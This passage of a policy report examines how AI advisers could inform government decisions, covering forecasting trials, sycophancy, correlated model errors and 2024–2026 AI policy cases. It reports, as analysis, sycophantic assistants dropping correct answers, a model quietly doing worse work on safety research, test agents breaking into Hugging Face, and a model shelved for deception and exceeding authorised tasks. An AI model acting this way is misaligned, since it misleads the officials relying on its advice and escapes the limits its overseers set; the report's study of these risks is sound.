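The minister needs a causal forecast, which compares what would happen under each choice if everything else stayed the same. AI systems could try to produce one by forecasting many combinations of circumstances, which would be too tedious for people. At least one company already does something similar, but no studies show how well it works. The institute plans to test the idea on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows. Good results would be encouraging, but they might not carry over to real countries, which don't follow fixed rules as a game does.

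Long-range forecasts pose a different problem, because scoring them could mean waiting 15 years. Forethought suggests training an AI system only on old data, so that researchers could ask it about later events and score the answers immediately. This is hard because web pages dated 2015 may contain later corrections. Telling a modern system to ignore its newer training data doesn't work. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research and other studies, casts doubt on several earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters, partly because the systems may have had access to information from after the forecast date.

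AI progress seems unusually difficult to predict. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of math problems, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one. One surprise doesn't refute a 5% forecast, but repeated underestimates suggest that officials should be wary of using these forecasts to plan for AI.

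### When people decide with AI help

An official may ignore a good AI forecast or follow a bad one, so trials need to measure how people use the help. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a trial at the Central Bank of Ireland that randomly gave some participants access to generative AI. On tasks that involved understanding documents, the group with AI did work of 17% higher quality and finished 34% faster. Participants who had started in the lower half gained most. On data analysis tasks, however, the AI group's work was 12% lower in quality, and they did not finish significantly faster.

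The systems have improved a great deal since then, so the 12% loss is weak evidence about how they would affect data analysis in late 2026. The trial also showed that the same tool can help with one part of a policy job and harm another, which is more likely to remain true. Staff who had seen it summarise a report well might reasonably have trusted it with a spreadsheet. The trial graded answers to set tasks, and it takes several more steps to turn good answers into good policy.

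*Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector* registered a closer test of policy work, due to begin in Australia in August 2024. Public servants would complete four fictional tasks, two with AI and two without, and outside officials would grade their work. The researchers don't appear to have published results.

Earlier experiments used much weaker AI, but they still help explain how people respond to advice. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes one with 991 participants, in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made people's forecasts 24–28% more accurate. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI help did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that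 involved creating something showed gains.

Suppose an AI adviser judges 90% of licence applications correctly, an official judges 70% correctly, and their errors are independent.

- Both are right in 63% of cases.
- Only the AI is right in 27%.
- Only the official is right in 7%.
- Both are wrong in 3%.

An official who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 90% of the time might both be right in 63% of cases and disagree in 34%. If the official follows the AI in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, the final decisions are right 63% + 17% = 80% of the time. That is 10 percentage points better than the official alone, but 10 points worse than following the AI every time. To beat the AI, the official would have to know when to overrule it. Vaccaro and colleagues did find gains where people were more accurate than the AI on their own, perhaps because such people can tell good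 advice from bad.

A trial in Kenya suggests that this ability matters outside the laboratory. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave randomly chosen small business owners access to a GPT-4 mentor through WhatsApp. They found no clear effect on average. With the mentor, owners whose businesses were doing well before the trial improved their results by about 15%, while those whose businesses were doing badly did about 8% worse. In an early version of the paper, the researchers suggested that the weaker owners had asked about harder problems.

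Weaker performers gained the most in the Irish trial but did worse with AI advice in the Kenyan one. The tasks may explain the difference. Someone summarising a document can check the answer against the text, but a shopkeeper advised to cut prices has to judge whether the advice suits the shop. A minister's decision on a new technology is more like the shopkeeper's. If the Kenyan result also applies to ministries, AI advisers could widen the gap between capable and struggling ones.

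### How governments use AI advice

Most published evaluations concern general office assistants. The UK government gave more than 20,000 civil servants an AI assistant for three months, for tasks such as drafting documents and summarising meetings. It reported time savings equivalent to nearly two working weeks per person per year. This could affect decisions if officials use the time to check evidence, but they could equally use it for other work.

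In the first half of 2024 the Australian Government distributed over 5,765 licences for Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. Agencies nominated the staff to receive them, so enthusiasts may have been overrepresented. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative AI (Copilot) in The Treasury* reported that almost two-thirds of users found the assistant suitable for basic administration. Copilot's value for complex work was limited, partly because security restrictions reduced its quality. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers for ANU's *The future of Generative AI in policy work* asked senior public servants from 22 Australian agencies about AI's potential and risks. Their answers are evidence of what officials expected at the time, and their views may have changed with newer models.

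These evaluations measured time, usefulness and opinions. No government seems to have published a trial in which some policy teams received AI forecasts, others didn't, and independent judges compared the resulting decisions. Such a trial would be cheap by the standards of government research. A ministry could randomise which of its routine submissions came with an AI analysis, record what the minister decided, and check the results a year later. It would take longer to learn whether AI advice improved a decision such as whether to license a reactor.

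### Advice that flatters

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five AI assistants, which often abandoned correct answers when a user questioned them. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings, and people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them over a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the update was too flattering, and the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users.

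The damage can be large even when the system usually answers honestly. Take the regulator whose 90% accurate test was worth 6. Suppose the test is now an AI adviser, and the regulator has let it know that approval would be welcome. If the adviser turns half of its warnings into passes, it will pass 95% of safe technologies but also 55% of harmful ones:

**0.8 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.55 × 60 = 7.6 − 6.6 = 1**

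The advice has lost most of its value. It would have none if the adviser suppressed 60% of its warnings, even though the adviser would still have as much information about the technology as before.

Officials can partly protect themselves from AI advice that merely agrees with them by asking for the analysis before revealing their own view, or by having a colleague ask the same question as though the colleague favoured the opposite policy. If the two answers differ, the AI is probably fitting its advice to the views of the person asking. These checks are easier with AI than with human advisers, who would remember the first conversation. But officials who enjoy being agreed with have little reason to run them.

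### Leaning too heavily on the answer

Harford worries that officials who ask an AI for a forecast will skip the thinking that forecasting used to require, just as people who have an AI write an essay miss the benefit of drafting it. Planning exercises are valuable partly because they make experts and decision-makers examine a problem together. Harford notes that Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Reading someone else's forecast may not have the same effect.

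Officials could keep much of this benefit by writing down their own probabilities before they see the AI's, then explaining any large difference between the two. They could also trust the AI too little, as forecasters with national security experience did when they ignored an algorithm's good advice.

An AI adviser's good record could encourage misplaced trust. A system that has forecast next month's oil price well may be no better than an official at judging a reactor's risks over 30 years. Forethought proposes training some AI systems to mislead people subtly, then testing whether users notice. If they don't, a ministry should assume that a faulty or hostile adviser could mislead it too.

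### One error in many offices

When several agencies review a technology separately, one may catch what another misses. Suppose three agencies each miss 10% of dangerous designs. If their errors are independent, all three will miss the same dangerous design 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all accept the answer of the same AI model, and it also misses 10%, all three will miss the same design 10% of the time, though the records will still list three reviews.

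Switching AI suppliers may help less than it seems. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. AI forecasters also rely on the same outside information. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price, although this doesn't prove that the systems copied it.

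Adding more models doesn't help if the extra ones are poor. In Metaculus's summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the team of ten. The developer of one of the better bots in the spring tournament combined several leading models, including Grok because its errors tended to differ from the others'. Governments could also combine strong models that tend to make different errors, and keep at least one human team that forms its view before seeing any AI's.

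### Advisers built by the firms they help to regulate

A ministry that wants advice on AI regulation may soon have to use a system made by one of the companies it regulates. If that system had even a slight tendency to find more objections to strict rules than to lenient ones, it would create the problem Crawford and Sobel described, in which an adviser has a stake in the decision. The company could cause this without instructing the model to lie, and might not know about the tendency.

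There is little evidence that such a bias affects policy advice. But in November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse work, without any indication in its output, when a task was framed as safety research. An official who received such work might never learn that the model could have done better, though the finding doesn't show a bias towards the company's commercial interests.

Forethought proposes that independent evaluators look for this kind of difference by asking pairs of questions that differ only in their implications for the developer, and checking whether the answers become vaguer or draw on different sources. For example, an evaluator could ask a model to analyze a safety rule for AI companies and the same rule for chemical companies. Governments could also compare models from rival firms, although rivals may share an interest in avoiding regulation.

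These tests need many questions. Suppose a model would complete 16% of the items in one version of a test and 10% in the other. An evaluator would need about 490 independent items for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. A ministry that asked its adviser a few dozen questions a year would be very unlikely to notice it, so governments would probably have to pool their tests or pay an outside body to run them.

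## How information has moved decisions about advanced AI so far

Governments have already had to respond to new information about advanced AI several times. Since 2024, California has rejected one AI safety bill and passed another, the US National Security Agency (NSA) has urged a faster switch to new encryption, and Congress has debated major AI bills without passing them. These cases suggest that information leads to quick decisions when one body has the authority to act, a remedy already exists, and few powerful people object. This explanation is plausible, but there are few cases, and other explanations fit some of them almost as well.

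### California rejects one bill and signs another

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to stop AI from causing catastrophes. It would have required developers to be able to turn off their models and to send safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed it (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024).

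Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, but wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". At his request, a group led by three academics reviewed that evidence over the next nine months. One of the three, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047.

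The group's final report came out on 17 June 2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, took no position on any particular bill. They argued that governments and the public know too little about what AI developers are doing, and suggested ways to find out more. Newsom signed a new law that September, a year to the day after the veto. The text of California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) follows most of the proposals:

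| Proposal in the report | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| More public information about safety | Large developers publish a safety framework, and developers publish a report with each new frontier model |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle serious safety risks |
| A system for reporting incidents | Developers report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days |
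| Risk assessment by outsiders | No outside assessment, but large developers disclose how far outsiders took part |
| Not relying on computing power alone to decide whom the rules cover | A computing threshold, plus a revenue test for the strictest duties |

The report probably influenced the law. Senator Scott Wiener's bill began the year with whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments in the Assembly, the lower house, later added the safety frameworks and transparency reports. In the law's opening section, the Legislature also credits the working group with sound principles.

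However, legislators left out the requirements that companies had most reason to dislike. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals would have required outside audits and, for some systems, a "kill switch". The final law required neither. Spanish authorities were similarly selective about citizens' proposals and tended to carry out the cheaper ones.

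Newsom criticized SB 1047's size threshold when he vetoed the bill, but he later signed SB 53, which also sets its threshold by the computing power used in training, at the same 10²⁶ operations. The liability rules and the industry's opposition may therefore have mattered more to him than the threshold did. More charitably, the report may have changed his mind, since it argued that the right threshold depends on a rule's purpose. A size threshold does less harm in a law that mainly requires disclosure than in one that imposes liability.

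Opposition was weaker the second time. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, had thanked Newsom for stopping the earlier bill, which it thought would stifle innovation. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and the Senate approved the final version by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The law took effect in January 2026. It mostly requires companies to disclose information, so any effect on safety will depend on what officials do with that information.

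### An international report that nobody had to act on

In November 2023, governments at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain agreed to support a review of the science of AI safety, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio became its chair. The review produced its first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. Ninety-six experts worked on the first. Thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated people to comment on drafts, but the experts kept control of the text. They summarised published research, explained where researchers disagreed and recommended no policies.

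This method gave the experts more independence than their counterparts on climate change have, because governments must approve the climate experts' summaries for policymakers line by line. It also made the report easy to welcome and then set aside. The report does not appear to be the stated reason for any law or regulation. Its influence is easiest to trace among other advisers. Bommasani and colleagues cite it and use its division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects. Some of its content may therefore have reached SB 53 indirectly, though the law would probably look much the same without it.

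The report was credible and fairly legitimate by Cash and colleagues' standards, but not very salient. Its two editions were timed for summits in Paris and New Delhi, where governments could issue declarations but not order a company to do anything. The United States and Britain declined to sign even the Paris declaration. The report may still have had the slow influence that Weiss called enlightenment, which a search for citations would probably miss.

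### Weaknesses in encryption

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, each working on its own, discovered mathematical weaknesses in certain encryption methods used online. Both were testing unreleased models at the time. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) say they promptly told the US government, but they have not published their methods or the exact dates. They add that the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers.

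*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces the private talks between the companies and the government back to the summer. On 2 December the NSA told the owners of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to the new standards. In a joint statement the same day, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA, and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight large technology companies backed the faster switch. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had planned to finish their own switch several years from now, moved the date to the first half of 2027.

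Officials could respond this way because most of the work on a remedy was already done. The new standards had existed since 2024. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that an executive order in June 2026 had already set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest. The discovery sped up an existing programme, much as the American cities readily adopted better wording for letters they already sent.

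Haste can make sense even if no attack is practical yet, because an enemy can record encrypted messages now and read them later.

**Latest safe date to switch = date an attack becomes practical − years the data must stay secret**

Suppose an attack on a government's encryption will become practical in 2040, and the government's messages must stay secret for ten years. The government should switch to new encryption by 2030. If new mathematics makes the attack practical three years earlier, in 2037, the deadline also moves three years earlier, to 2027.

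But switching in haste is risky, and few outsiders can judge how risky. Soghoian (2026) warns in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that a rushed switch will cost more than a planned one and could put important systems out of action. The NSA's guidance told operators to remove several encryption methods but did not say that anyone had broken them. NIST (2026), the agency that sets the civilian standards, named no algorithms either. A hospital that can't replace everything at once therefore doesn't know what to replace first. Without these details, rumours spread and cryptocurrency prices plunged. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a US official told people they didn't have to hoard food.

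The advice is also hard to assess because the NSA, like the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model, has interests of its own. It breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and Soghoian asks whether it already knew about the weaknesses. But an agency that wanted to exploit them would be unlikely to urge everyone to stop using the affected systems. The advice is easier to believe because it goes against the NSA's interest in breaking codes.

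The same information also led to a more disputed decision. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work has been on hold since October. The NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

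OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions. Researchers and cryptographers have complained about the pause, and Soghoian expects foreign companies to do the work instead. But the NSA made its request privately, so most critics could object only after the research had stopped.

### Congress after the break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI conceded in August that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The break-in was public knowledge within weeks, unlike the cryptographic weaknesses, and hundreds of legislators could respond to it.

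Members of Congress responded mainly with proposals. In mid-September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). As of that week, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

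By 4 December there were three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, and none was law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how far they go:

- **FRONTIER Act:** sets no binding federal safety standards.
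- **MONITOR Act:** requires government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act:** puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for some of the harm their models do. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Events since the summer may have changed what legislators were willing to propose. In June, before the break-in, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports one safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. None of the three December proposals, including Trahan's own FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws.

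Companies were also trying to influence the result. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous models harder to stop than they already were.

The White House acted faster than Congress. Its task force on advanced AI, the SI Force, gave developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, a measure that California's legislators had dropped the year before. VandeHei reports that the administration has also rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, mostly without publicizing it. Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as a way to make that practice law. A law would last longer, because a president can abandon an informal practice as easily as Japan's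 new government abandoned the nuclear phase-out.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

A company can act on information about its own product without waiting for a vote. On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

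The decision seems to have followed directly from the tests, and it went against OpenAI's commercial interest in releasing the model on time. But OpenAI lost perhaps only a month or two, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The case is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do if a test result meant giving up its best model for years. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after the break-in, and outsiders can't tell whether the government had any part in the decision.

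### One authority, a known remedy and little opposition

The proposed explanation fits most of these decisions, though not all of them equally well.

| Decision | One body could act | Known remedy | Little opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model | Yes | Yes | Apparently | Shelved before release |
| Faster encryption switch | Mostly | Yes | Yes | NSA advice within months |
| Pause in cryptography research | Unclear | Yes | No | In place within months |
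| SB 53 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Law three months after the report |
| International report | No | None proposed | Not tested | No known decision |
| Federal AI law | No | Disputed | No | None by early December |

The research pause fits the pattern least well, because the companies complied even though the NSA's legal authority was doubtful and many experts disagreed. Secrecy may have taken the place of the agreement present in other cases, by keeping opponents out of the decision until it had taken effect.

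SB 53 shows a different problem, which is that opposition depends on what a bill requires. Companies objected less in 2025 partly because the bill required less of them. Almost any proposal can win acceptance if legislators remove enough of it. Low opposition therefore explains why a law passed, but it doesn't show whether the information had much effect on the law.

Shocking events, rather than information, may explain some of these decisions, but a shock was neither necessary nor sufficient for a law. California passed SB 53 without having had an AI disaster, and the Hugging Face break-in had not led to a federal law more than four months later. The break-in may still have made OpenAI more cautious in September and legislators bolder by December. The discovery about encryption both informed and shocked the officials who heard of it, so that case can't separate the effect of information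 from the effect of shock.

Congress may also be slow. It has recently enacted only about 2% of introduced bills, and it passed its polygraph law more than four years after the Office of Technology Assessment's review. Four months without an AI law is therefore very weak evidence that the information failed. Congress did pass the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, but those attacks killed almost 3,000 people, and party leaders agreed on what to do.

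The most serious weakness is that the explanation came after the cases. On a generous count, it fits five of the six decisions in the table. Suppose a false explanation has a 50% chance of fitting each decision. It will fit at least five of the six about 11% of the time, but if someone considers 20 such explanations, the chance that at least one does this well is about 90%.

New decisions would be a better test, as long as researchers classified them before knowing the results. Predicting that the NSA will act before Congress wouldn't help much, because anyone who thinks Congress is slow would predict the same. A more useful comparison would keep the decision-maker the same and vary the remedy. When the White House learned about the encryption weaknesses, it already had a programme it could accelerate, but nobody has a proven way to make a deceptive model honest. If the White House responded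 just as quickly to evidence of deception, having a known remedy would matter less than the explanation implies.

### Where better advice could have changed the result

Getting the working group's report sooner would have saved California a year at most. If the report had existed in the summer of 2024, the legislature might have passed something like SB 53 instead of SB 1047. An AI adviser could have summarised the research in an afternoon, but it would have lacked Li's reputation. Li had criticised SB 1047, so her approval may have reassured companies about SB 53.

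Better evidence might have helped legislators decide on outside audits. They had a report that favoured audits in principle, but no trial had tested, across several models, whether auditors could find risks that the developers had missed. Such a trial would have either made audits harder to drop or given legislators a good reason to drop them.

The International AI Safety Report needed a clearer connection to a decision more than greater accuracy. Its experts could stay neutral and still write short papers on choices that particular governments face, such as which incidents companies should report. The German parliament's technology assessment office does something similar.

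Advice could make the largest difference to encryption, where officials still have to decide which systems to replace first and need to know how soon someone abroad will find the same weaknesses. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese companies kept working at the same pace, a 60-day pause would use up two-thirds of that lead in this field. A pause is worth more if rivals are three years from finding the weaknesses than if they are three months away. Estimating how long rivals will take requires a causal forecast, and the reliability of AI advisers at such forecasts is still largely untested.

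In Congress, advisers could compare the three bills clause by clause and suggest a compromise. A deliberative poll, like the citizen forums on AI, could show what informed voters would accept. Neither would require House or Senate leaders to hold a vote.

At OpenAI, by contrast, the test result seems to have determined the decision, so more accurate tests would improve decisions fairly directly. If the tests had wrongly passed GPT-6.1 Astra, the company would presumably have released it in October.
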